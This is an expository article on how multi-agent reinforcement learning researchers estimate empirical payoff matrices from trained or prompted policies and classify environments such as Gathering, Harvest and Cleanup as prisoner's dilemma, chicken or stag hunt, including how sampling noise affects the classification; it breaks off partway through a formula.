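# Classifying learned multi-agent environments as prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt

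## The three dilemmas and why learned policies have to be measured

A social dilemma is a situation in which choices that make sense for each individual can leave everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, each fishing boat gains by catching a little more, but if they all do, the stock collapses. Game theorists usually study such situations as small payoff tables in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The best known are the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, which differ in what drives a player to defect.

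Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field in which several computer agents learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world, use the same names for the worlds they build. But the designer of such a world writes rules like "an apple is worth one point", which don't specify the payoffs for cooperating or defecting. It may not be obvious which behaviour counts as which. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to measure those payoffs from agents that have already learned to play. The result is one of the small tables, so interpreting it depends on the theory of those tables.

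### Four payoffs and four conditions

Two players each choose once, at the same time, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). If swapping the players changes nothing, four payoffs describe the whole game. Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, when both defect. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation.

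Leibo and colleagues, who take the formulation from the sociologists Macy and Flache, count the game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being the one exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

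The third condition ensures that players can't do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. If R were 3, T 7 and S 0, two players who met repeatedly could take turns defecting and average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) traces the condition to work on the prisoner's dilemma in the 1960s, where its purpose was to rule out this kind of tacit collusion. The second condition is redundant once the others hold. If P > S, then R > P > S. If T > R, the third condition puts S below 2R − T, which is below R.

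The fourth condition contains the two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T minus R, when that is positive. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, P minus S, when that is positive. Both terms refer here only to payoff differences, not to feelings, as in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016). Greed alone makes the game chicken, fear alone makes it a stag hunt, and the two together make it a prisoner's dilemma. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) arranges the games by these motives in a two-by-two grid, with "no dilemma" where neither is present.

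Leibo and colleagues illustrate the types with these numbers:

| Game | R | S | T | P | T − R | P − S | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | One cooperates, the other defects (either way round) |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |

Fatima and colleagues draw the boundaries a little differently. They start from an older, looser definition by Liebrand and mention the turn-taking condition only for the prisoner's dilemma. Their example of chicken has R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, so T + S equals 2R and the game is not a social dilemma under the four conditions above. For the stag hunt, the four conditions are the looser ones, because none of them compares T with P. A pure coordination game, in which players gain only by matching (say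 R = 4, P = 1 and S = T = 0), meets all four and counts as a stag hunt. Fatima and colleagues' ordering would exclude it because it requires T to be at least as large as P. These differences matter more when the four payoffs come from a simulation and can take any values than they do in a textbook.

### The equilibria, and why the type matters

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Two comparisons are enough to find the equilibria in a two-by-two game: R with T when the other player cooperates, and S with P when the other player defects.

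In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whether the other player cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. In chicken, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect (4 against 3) and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate (1 against 0), so the stable outcomes are those in which one player defects and the other cooperates. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to do the same as the other player, whether that is cooperating (4 against 3) or defecting (1 against 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

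Chicken and the stag hunt each have one more equilibrium, in which the players randomise. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. In chicken, the expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q for cooperating and 4q for defecting. In the stag hunt, it is 4q for cooperating and 1 + 2q for defecting. With these numbers, the two payoffs are equal at q = 1/2 in both games. When more than half of a population playing chicken cooperates, defecting does better, so the share of cooperators falls back towards a half. In a population playing the stag hunt, cooperating does better when more than half cooperate and defecting does better when fewer do, so the population moves towards all cooperating or all defecting. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) calls the greed-only region "coexistence", the fear-only region "bistability", the region with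 both "defection", and the region where both gaps are negative "harmony".

How to encourage cooperation depends on the type of dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, trusting the other player doesn't help, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Either the payoffs must change or the players must meet again and have some way to respond to defection. In chicken, some cooperation survives without intervention, and the remedy is to reduce the gain from exploiting the player who cooperates. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation sustains itself once established, so it can be enough to convince each player that the other will cooperate.

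The signs of the two gaps, greed and fear, determine the type of dilemma, but their sizes can also matter. Kitts and colleagues simulated agents on a grid who played prisoner's dilemmas with their eight neighbours and copied whichever neighbour scored best. They ran about 13 million simulations, varying greed and fear separately while keeping every game a prisoner's dilemma. Greed and fear had clearly different effects on how much cooperation survived, even though no agent responded differently to them. To compare games whose rewards come in different units, Valencia-Romero and Grogan use a rescaling from Ahn and colleagues that divides each gap by the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. That difference is 4 in all three matrices above, so every gap becomes plus or minus one quarter.

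### From single choices to policies

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single act. Leibo and colleagues object that real dilemmas unfold over time, that people see only part of what is happening, and that one party can see what the other is starting to do and react before the other has finished. They use Markov games to capture these features.

In a Markov game, the world is in some state at each step. All players act at once, and each receives its own reward. The next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions, and may also depend on chance. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the state, called its observation. An ordinary payoff table is the special case with one state, full observation and only two actions, C and D.

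Gathering, one of the two games that Leibo and colleagues built, illustrates the general case. Two players move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam remove a player from the game for a fixed number of frames. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other player is out. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

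A policy is an agent's full rule for choosing actions from what it observes: for every possible observation, it gives a probability to each action. The return is what the agent collects over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues' default was 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The expected return depends on the starting state and on both players' policies: how many apples a peaceful forager brings home depends a good deal on whether the other player shoots.

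The agents learn their policies independently. Each has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected return from taking a given action on a given observation and choosing well afterwards. Training repeatedly nudges the estimate for an action towards the reward that followed it plus γ times the best estimate for the next observation. At the start of training the agent always acts at random. By the end it does so one time in ten and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. The update makes no reference to the other player's rewards or reasoning and treats that player as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the other player is also learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, list this non-stationarity among the field's basic difficulties and note that independent learners perform worse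 because they ignore it. Leibo and colleagues accept the difficulty because they want to describe the social behaviour that emerges from self-interested agents who do no reasoning about each other's learning.

The behavior that agents learn does not by itself show which dilemma they face. Two agents may learn to leave each other alone because neither has learned to shoot well, even in an environment where a competent shooter would do better. Identifying the dilemma requires the payoffs for combinations of cooperation and defection, including those the agents never reached in training.

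The reward function does not contain those payoffs, and none of the eight actions is "cooperate". Peaceful and aggressive players both walk towards apples, and firing at an empty corner harms nobody. Even a hit on the rival means little in isolation, since an agent that fires once in an episode, when cornered, differs from one that hunts the rival down each time it reappears. Only the pattern over many steps distinguishes them, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to policies rather than actions. A policy can fire never, occasionally or all the time, so cooperativeness is a matter of degree. Sorting policies into two classes therefore requires a cut-off on some measure of behaviour, such as how often the agent fires.

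With eight options at each of 1,000 steps, a single player has about 10⁹⁰³ possible action sequences, far too many to compute the payoffs directly from the rules. An agent also has to learn both which choice to make and how to carry it out, which Du and colleagues consider the most important difference from the tables. Taking a rival out of the game requires finding it, facing it and hitting it twice, so the agent's skill at this limits the temptation payoff T.

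### Small games estimated from large ones

Empirical game-theoretic analysis handles the large number of strategies by restricting the players to a few policies. The analyst simulates the combinations of those policies many times, enters the average returns in a table, and analyses the table as an ordinary game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) calls the result an empirical game and stresses that it is a model. It covers only some of the full game's strategies, and its entries carry sampling error.

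Their running example is a series of auctions with three bidders. Each bidder follows one of three rules: bid 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the next item would add to the value of what it has already won. After 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of rules, the only equilibrium without randomising had all three bidding 30 percent, for an average payoff of 51.5. A rule outside these three could in principle upset that equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues later simulated a bidder who offered 40 percent against two who offered 30 percent. It earned about 50.5, so the equilibrium held against that rule.

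The approach grew out of research on automated trading. In *Analyzing Complex Strategic Interactions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Walsh, Das, Tesauro and Kephart (2002) studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three hand-written strategies. Wellman and colleagues describe it as the first paper to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation, although Walsh's dissertation had included an example a year earlier. Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006) gave the approach its name. Leibo and colleagues (2017) extended it by filling the table with policies that agents had learned, sorted into cooperators and defectors, and checking the entries against the four dilemma conditions.

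### The formal definition

Let M be a two-player Markov game, and let Πᶜ and Πᴰ be two sets of policies with no member in common, the cooperators and the defectors. Take a policy c from Πᶜ and a policy d from Πᴰ. Write V₁(x, y; s) for the expected return to player 1 when play starts in state s, player 1 follows policy x and player 2 follows policy y, and V₂(x, y; s) for player 2's expected return in the same match. Then

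- R(s) = V₁(c, c; s) = V₂(c, c; s)
- P(s) = V₁(d, d; s) = V₂(d, d; s)
- S(s) = V₁(c, d; s) = V₂(d, c; s)
- T(s) = V₁(d, c; s) = V₂(c, d; s)

These four numbers form the empirical payoff matrix. The triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ) is a sequential social dilemma when the matrix satisfies conditions 1 to 4 for some states s.

The definition applies to a triple, so a Markov game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt only relative to chosen sets of cooperating and defecting policies, and a different choice can give a different answer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point by locating the dilemma in the game over policies and not in any single state, so it has to be measured rather than assumed. The two sets also need not cover every policy. Leibo and colleagues expect some policies to be too aggressive to count as cooperators and too mild to count as defectors, and the matrix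 excludes them.

The wording does not specify whether every pair of a cooperator and a defector must induce a matrix that meets the conditions, or whether one pair is enough. In their experiments, Leibo and colleagues sample many pairs and average the results, so they test the typical cooperator against the typical defector.

The double equalities assume that the two players are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) instead gives each player its own payoffs. Greed then counts as present only if T exceeds R for both players, and fear only if P exceeds S for both.

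## How trained policies are labelled cooperators or defectors

The formal definition doesn't specify how to obtain the cooperating and defecting policies. Researchers have used four methods: training agents in settings that make them mild or aggressive, taking an ability away from some agents, changing how much agents benefit from each other's rewards, and telling a language model which role to play. These methods produce noticeably different defectors, which can change the measured dilemma.

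### Training in mild and harsh settings

Leibo and colleagues label a policy π by how aggressively it behaves, measured as α(π). The experimenter picks two cut-offs, αᶜ and αᴰ, and counts a policy as a cooperator if α(π) < αᶜ and as a defector if α(π) > αᴰ. A wider gap between the cut-offs leaves more policies unlabelled, which keeps borderline cases out of the comparison but limits the result to fairly extreme behaviour.

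In Gathering, the measure is the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both players are in the game. A successful attacker spends much of the episode alone with nobody to fire at, so a raw count could make it look less aggressive than an agent that keeps missing. The rate counts all shots, including misses and accidental ones. Late in training, agents choose randomly among eight actions on one step in ten, so an agent that never chose to fire would still do so on about one step in 80. If the random actions are on during measurement, the cut-offs have to allow for that baseline.

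To get policies at both ends of the scale, Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps under many combinations of apple regrowth time and the time a tagged player stays out of the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

Leibo and colleagues labelled each policy in the payoff experiments by its training setting. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals counted as cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals counted as defectors. They report no values for the two cut-offs. Their beam-use measurements support the labels for the groups as a whole, but a policy from a harsh setting would count as a defector even if it were unusually peaceful.

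They did the same in their second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. They measured cooperation by the average number of wolves within the radius at a capture. The cooperators came from settings with a wide radius and a large bonus for joint captures, and the defectors from settings with a narrow radius and a small bonus. This measure depends partly on the setting, since a wider radius takes in more wolves even if they move as before. The cooperator label also covers both wolves that first found each other and then hunted together and wolves that found the prey and waited for their partner.

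Labelled policies also have to play in settings they were not trained in, which makes their payoffs harder to interpret. Leibo and colleagues estimated a payoff matrix for each combination of apple regrowth and removal time they tested, so a cooperator trained where apples were plentiful also played where they were scarce. If it earned little there, the reason could be its peaceful behaviour or its lack of training in that setting.

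Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, applied the method to a simulated water system. Four controllers draw water from one plant, which starts with 0.5 units and gains a constant amount at each step. Each open valve takes 0.025 units per step. If all four valves stay open and nothing flows in, the plant runs dry after five steps and the episode ends. With an inflow of 0.1 units per step, all four can stay open indefinitely. Pretorius and colleagues varied the inflow to produce cooperating and defecting behaviour, and treated restraint as the sign of cooperation.

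Restraint in using water is evidence of cooperation only where the water can run out. When the inflow is ample, a controller that never closes its valve harms nobody, so it has no reason to learn restraint. In Gathering, by contrast, plentiful apples kept agents peaceful, so an experimenter can't assume that abundance produces cooperators in every environment.

### Taking an ability away

The first recipe depends on what the agents happen to learn. Changing what they can do gives the experimenter tighter control. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) did this with twelve agents harvesting apples that grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby. In one comparison, only some agents had a beam that could remove others for 25 steps. In other comparisons, the two groups differed in speed, discount factor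 (0.99 against 0.9) or neural network size. Perolat and colleagues called the groups L and R, not defectors and cooperators.

The neutral names were a sensible choice, because it is hard to call an agent a cooperator merely because it can't tag. In this game, tagging reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time and let the apples recover, even though it looks like aggression. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam for everyone, harvesting became considerably less sustainable. Agents that have the beam also don't always use it. In the main experiment, where all agents could tag, they quickly learned not to, and started again only much later, when apples had become scarce. A label based on the ability to tag can therefore stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes.

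*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used restrictions to define cooperation and defection explicitly. Its two five-player games, Harvest and Cleanup, are now standard in the field.

In Harvest, each apple gives a reward of 1, and the chance that a new one grows in an empty spot depends on how many apples are nearby. The chance per step is 5 percent with three or more, 2 percent with two, 0.5 percent with one and zero with none. Taking the last apple in a patch therefore stops growth there for the rest of the episode. Hughes and colleagues made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, while letting defectors pick any apple.

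In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and once it covers 40 percent, no apples grow. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. Cleaning brings no direct reward and takes an agent away from the apples. Hughes and colleagues made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean. They gave the remaining agents a small reward for the group's success to encourage them to clean.

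The restriction applies to cooperators in Harvest and to defectors in Cleanup, so the labels mean different things in the two environments. A Harvest cooperator is forced to leave the last apple, so it can't adapt when a defector is about to strip the patch, as an agent that had learned restraint might. A Cleanup cooperator is able to clean, but whether it does depends on whether the group reward is large enough and whether it has learned that cleaning leads to apples.

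Both games also let an agent fine another with a beam, which reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Neither label takes fining into account, so an agent that cleans the river diligently could still count as a cooperator if it fined every agent it saw.

### Changing whose rewards count

Agents can also keep all their abilities while the experimenter changes what they are trying to maximise. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its own return and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i then maximises

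sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' returns)

where Rᵢ is what it collects itself. At s = 1 the agent is fully selfish. At s = 1/n it values everyone's rewards equally.

Willis and colleagues applied this to seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. They trained defectors with s = 1 and cooperators at what they call the self-interest level, roughly the largest s at which agents that start out selfish still learn to cooperate fully. This level was about 0.29 in Harvest and 0.25 in Cleanup. At those values, an agent's own apple is worth 2.5 times as much to it as another agent's apple in Harvest, and twice as much in Cleanup.

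Rewarding agents with equal shares makes learning harder, though it would seem the more natural way to define a cooperator. An agent that gets the same reward whoever picks an apple has trouble working out which of its own actions helped, and it can do well by letting the others work. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast-running social dilemma environments, took its cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and its defectors from agents trained on their individual rewards. In Cleanup, groups trained on the common reward earned about 970 on average, while groups whose agents gave another agent's reward half the weight of their own earned about 1,780. The common-reward agents in this game were trained to cooperate but did not do it very well, so their payoff for mutual cooperation understates what cooperation could achieve.

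Willis and colleagues also made sure their agents knew the game before facing competition. In Cleanup, a single agent first practised alone, with pollution capped so that any cleaning made some apples grow. The policies that later received labels all started from agents with this kind of solo experience, so the selfish ones knew how to clean and could decide when it was worthwhile.

In Harvest, the policies behaved as their labels suggest. The selfish agents typically took the last apple in a patch, and the reward-sharing agents were more restrained. The difference was smaller in Cleanup, where both kinds cleaned but the reward-sharing agents typically started cleaning at a lower pollution level. A label based on training reward therefore still has to be checked against the agent's behaviour.

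Another weakness is the small number of training runs behind the labels. Willis and colleagues did five training runs for each condition but took the labelled policies from one selfish run and one reward-sharing run. They then played 225 episodes for each mix of cooperators and defectors. Playing that many episodes averages out chance differences between episodes, but not the peculiarities of the two training runs. If the chosen selfish run produced policies that clean unusually often, every episode with those policies would be affected.

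### Giving a language model a role

The newest method involves no training. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-6-Luna for both cooperators and defectors and changed one item in its instructions. The instructions describe a cooperator as caring about the whole group and willing to give up some of its own apples and spend time on work that helps everyone. They describe a defector as caring only about its own score. The game rewards each agent individually in both cases.

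Guo and colleagues tested teams of five with every number of cooperators from zero to five, using three random seeds for each number. Each seed fixes the map and hidden rules for five trials of up to 400 steps. Agents keep their roles throughout, don't know anyone else's role and can't communicate, but each carries its notes and discoveries from one trial to the next. The payoffs are averages over the five trials.

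Agents in this version of Cleanup have to discover how to clean, because the rules are hidden. An agent picks up two tools in a particular order, and only seven of the sixteen possible pairs affect the waste. Without assigned roles, teams of GPT-6-Luna took 67 steps to clear their first piece of waste in the first trial, but about 14 in later trials. A cooperator's payoff therefore combines an early period, when it may try to clean without knowing how, and a later period, when it knows how.

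Here the label reflects an instruction, which the model may follow more or less closely. The situation also strongly influences what agents do. In one trial without roles, an agent ate 39 apples without firing once or entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 pieces of waste and ate nothing. Both were GPT-6-Luna with the same instructions. The agents also watch each other, and some concluded from their notes that others would clean and that they could concentrate on harvesting. A prompted defector can clean in the first trial and stop in the second because someone else has taken over. The labelled policy is therefore a way of responding to others, and it may produce quite different behaviour in a different team.

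The phrase "work that helps everyone" in the role prompt nearly describes cleaning, so it gives the cooperator a hint about what to do as well as a reason to do it. A prompt that mentioned only the group's total score would give the reason without the hint.

### What a Cleanup defector does

Because several groups have used some version of Cleanup, it is a good place to compare the recipes.

| Study | Where the defector comes from | What it does about the river |
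|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Loses the ability to clean | Nothing |
| Guo and colleagues (*SocialJax*) | Trains on its own reward | Cleans very little |
| Willis and colleagues | Practises alone, then trains on its own reward | Cleans, but later than cooperators |
| Guo and colleagues (*OpenSocialJax*) | Gets a self-interested role | Is free to clean or not |

The two middle rows use nearly the same rule, but their defectors behave differently. In *SocialJax*, selfishly trained agents cleaned about 9 river tiles and ended up earning nothing, while agents trained on the common reward cleaned about 110. In a recording of selfish agents from Willis and colleagues' experiments, three of the seven players cleaned at the start of the episode, left for the apples as soon as they appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. The solo practice is a likely reason for the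 difference, although the two versions of the game also differ in layout and other details.

How defectors treat the river can change the measured dilemma, mainly through P, the payoff for mutual defection. Hughes and colleagues' five defectors can't clean the river, which starts out too dirty for apples to grow. Leaving fines aside, each of them therefore earns exactly zero, however long it has trained. A cooperator that replaces one of them can't earn less than zero, even if it grows no apples, so S can't fall below P. This rules out fear but not greed, so the result may resemble chicken but can't be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

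Fear becomes possible when defectors clean late. A whole team of them still gets some apples, because at least one of them goes to the river once apples stop growing. A cooperator on such a team starts cleaning earlier, so it may keep pollution below the level at which the others would start and end up doing all the work. It could easily have earned more as a late cleaner.

Suppose that in a two-player game where defectors can't clean, the payoffs are those of chicken from the previous section: R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0. Now suppose the defectors clean late instead, which raises P to 2. The other three payoffs can stay roughly the same, because a late cleaner has no reason to start when a cooperator keeps the river clean. P now exceeds S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the rules of the world and the cooperators haven't changed.

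Letting defectors clean doesn't guarantee fear. Guo and colleagues found greed but no fear in Cleanup with GPT-6-Luna's prompted defectors. They had to measure this, whereas removing the ability to clean determines whether there is fear before any measurement.

### Do the labels build in the dilemma?

One could object that this method is circular. The experimenter decides which policies count as cooperators and which as defectors, so the social dilemma found afterwards may exist only because of how the policies were labelled.

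The usual reply is that the labels determine which policies play, and the game determines what they earn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* therefore tests the structure of the payoff matrix, and the test can have a negative result. Labelling policies as defectors and cooperators does not guarantee that a defector earns more than a cooperator or that a team of cooperators does well.

Some of the matrices that Leibo and colleagues estimated for Gathering and Wolfpack failed the conditions, even though the labels came from the same procedure as in the cases that passed. The types also don't always match expectations. Guo and colleagues matched the *SocialJax* environments with classical dilemmas according to how each one seems to work. They list Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or gold together, as a stag hunt, which should show fear, but it mainly showed greed. They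 list Mushrooms as chicken, which should show greed, but it showed fear. In these two cases, the labels did not simply reproduce the designers' beliefs.

The most instructive labelling failure is in the version of Mushrooms that Willis and colleagues tested. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 0.4 points to each of the five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones profits later when others eat the new ones. Eating green can therefore serve an agent's own interest, even though red gives it more immediately. Agents trained in gradually growing groups learned this, but agents that started in the full group did not. Willis and colleagues labelled the former cooperators, because they achieved the highest total, and the latter defectors, although both had trained only on their own rewards.

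Individual agents generally got more reward by cooperating, and the group's total reward was highest with one defector. This violated their requirement that the total rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation, so they concluded that the environment is not a social dilemma. The case is good evidence against circularity, because the policies had been labelled and no dilemma appeared. It is weaker evidence about the mushroom game itself, because these defectors were selfish agents that had missed a better selfish strategy. Guo and colleagues also found fear in a different version of the game, using different labels.

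How good the reply is therefore depends on how the defectors were produced. It works best for a defector that has all its abilities and has learned to use them in its own interest. Even then, some of the result follows from the training. If selfish agents train together until none can gain by changing its policy, then by definition none can gain by switching to a cooperative one, so the payoff for mutual defection, P, is at least as large as the payoff for a lone cooperator, S. This is still a finding about the game, because it means that selfish learning has reached a stable outcome. Matches between the policies are needed to determine whether that outcome is worse than mutual cooperation, and whether defecting against cooperators earns more than cooperating with them.

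Using handicapped agents leaves less for the measurement to determine. In Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup, a group of defectors earns zero, so fear is impossible from the start, and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection as soon as the cooperators earn anything. The measurement can still show whether greed is present and whether the cooperators clean enough to earn something. It can't show what a group of selfish agents would earn, because selfish agents, unlike these defectors, could clean if they had to.

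Their Harvest has the opposite bias. There the defectors can do everything that the cooperators can, and can also pick the last apples. A defector that had learned to play perfectly against a given set of co-players would always get at least a cooperator's return, because it could leave those apples alone. The experiment can still show how much higher defectors' returns are, and whether everyone ends up worse off when all agents defect. Defectors can get lower returns than cooperators, but only if they have learned imperfectly or face co-players they didn't train with.

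Wellman and colleagues tested their auction equilibrium by adding a bidding rule that was not among the original three. An experimenter could test how much the handicap matters in Cleanup in a similar way, by training one selfish agent that is able to clean alongside four defectors that are not. If the new agent learns to clean and earns more than zero, then mutual defection is not stable among selfish agents that are able to clean, and the zero in the payoff matrix is a result of the handicap. The same test is worth running on defectors that were trained selfishly, because the *SocialJax* agents earned nothing even though they were able to clean the river.

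## Estimating a two-player payoff matrix and reading its type

Once the experimenter has a set of cooperators and a set of defectors, they can find the dilemma type by running many matches and calculating the differences between payoffs. Leibo and colleagues used the following procedure for Gathering and Wolfpack, and later studies of two-player games follow it closely.

1. Fix one setting of the environment's rules. In Gathering, that means one regrowth time for apples and one removal time for tagged players. Each setting gets its own matrix.
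2. Draw a cooperator and a defector at random for player 1, and do the same for player 2.
3. Play all four pairings for one episode each, with learning switched off: two cooperators, two defectors, and the two mixed pairs.
4. Enter each player's return in the cell for that pairing.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new draws until the averages in the cells settle.
6. Read off R, P, S and T from the cells, averaging over the two players.
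7. Check that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S.
8. Compute the two gaps, T − R for greed and P − S for fear. Their signs give the type.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to discount the returns in step 4. The formal definition uses discounted returns. With Gathering's default discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 steps of a 1,000-step episode carry about 95 percent of the weight. Leibo and colleagues, however, describe the entries simply as the rewards from an episode. The choice can matter when a defector chases its rival early in the game and eats alone afterwards, because discounting shrinks the later gains more than the early losses.

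Step 6 pools the two players, which can hide a difference between them if they are not interchangeable. For example, if T − R is 3 for player 1 and −1 for player 2, the average is 1, which looks like greed even though player 2 has no reason to exploit a cooperator. A constant difference between the players' payoffs does not cause this problem. *Fairness over Equality* includes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to every possible sentence. The extra years cancel in both subtractions, so greed and fear are one year each for both prisoners.

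### The fear and greed plane

Leibo and colleagues plot each matrix as a point, with P − S on the horizontal axis and T − R on the vertical axis. The signs of the two gaps divide the plane into quadrants:

| | P − S negative (no fear) | P − S positive (fear) |
|---|---|---|
| **T − R positive (greed)** | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **T − R negative (no greed)** | No dilemma | Stag hunt |

In the lower left quadrant, a player does better by cooperating whether the other player cooperates or defects, so self-interest is enough to produce mutual cooperation.

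A point's position on the plane doesn't show whether the game is a social dilemma, because the plane leaves out the difference between R and P. If P is larger than R, two defectors do better than two cooperators, and the defectors may just be better players. Such a game can still have both greed and fear, which puts it in the prisoner's dilemma quadrant. Leibo and colleagues therefore mark games that fail the first condition, R > P, as non-dilemmas in their plot.

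The turn-taking condition, 2R > T + S, also depends on R − P. Since R − S equals (R − P) + (P − S), the condition is the same as

(T − R) − (P − S) < R − P

Chicken is the type most likely to fail this condition, because P − S is negative there and subtracting it makes the left side larger. Fatima and colleagues' example of chicken fails for this reason, even though its point is well inside the chicken quadrant. Its gaps are 1 and −1, so the left side is 2, the same as R − P. A stag hunt always passes if R exceeds P, because its left side is negative.

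The distance from the axes is also informative. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) uses the same two gaps as separate measures of how strong a dilemma is. The paper sets R to 1 and P to 0, so both gaps are in units of the benefit from mutual cooperation. In its simulations, 900 agents on a grid played prisoner's dilemmas with their four neighbours, all learning through one shared neural network. With the two gaps kept equal, cooperation fell as they grew from 0.1 to 0.4. It also fell as the agents explored more.

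Weng and Lee chose their payoffs by hand. Dividing both gaps by R − P puts an estimated matrix on their scale. A greed of 5 apples then has a strength of 0.1 if mutual cooperation yields 50 more apples than mutual defection, and 1 if it yields 5 more.

### How sampling noise can change the type

Each payoff is an average over a limited number of episodes, so the true point may be some distance from the measured one. Wellman and colleagues note that many techniques for analysing simulated games treat the estimated payoffs as exact. This is risky for a game near an axis, where a small error can change the type.

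Take an invented game with true payoffs R = 20, T = 21, S = 9 and P = 10. Greed and fear are both 1, so it is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each estimated payoff has a standard error of 1, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of √2, or about 1.41. The true greed of 1 is then about 0.71 standard errors above zero, and the estimate comes out positive about 76 percent of the time. The same holds for fear. A repeat of the whole measurement gives these results:

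| Measured type | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.76 × 0.76 | 58% |
| Chicken | 0.76 × 0.24 | 18% |
| Stag hunt | 0.24 × 0.76 | 18% |
| Neither motive | 0.24 × 0.24 | 6% |

The other conditions would almost never fail, since R exceeds P by 10 and 2R exceeds T + S by 10. The researcher would therefore get the wrong type about four times in ten, from a matrix that looks normal. An error of 1 is only 5 percent of R, which would be acceptable for estimating how much cooperators earn. It is a large error for identifying the type, which depends on small differences between large numbers.

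Using four times as many episodes halves the standard errors and raises the chance of identifying the right game type to about 85 percent. Using sixteen times as many raises that chance to more than 99 percent.

The assumption that errors are independent may also fail, because T and S come from the same matches. In a game like Gathering, an extra apple for the defector is often one fewer for the cooperator. When T is overestimated, S therefore tends to be underestimated, which inflates both greed and fear. These correlated errors make a false chicken or stag hunt less likely and a false "neither" more likely.

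A stricter calculation makes no assumption about how returns vary, except that they stay within a known range. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) rescales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and considers a table in which every entry is an average of n independent episodes. The probability that all entries are within ε of their true values is then at least the product, over all entries, of

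1 − 2e^(−2ε²n)

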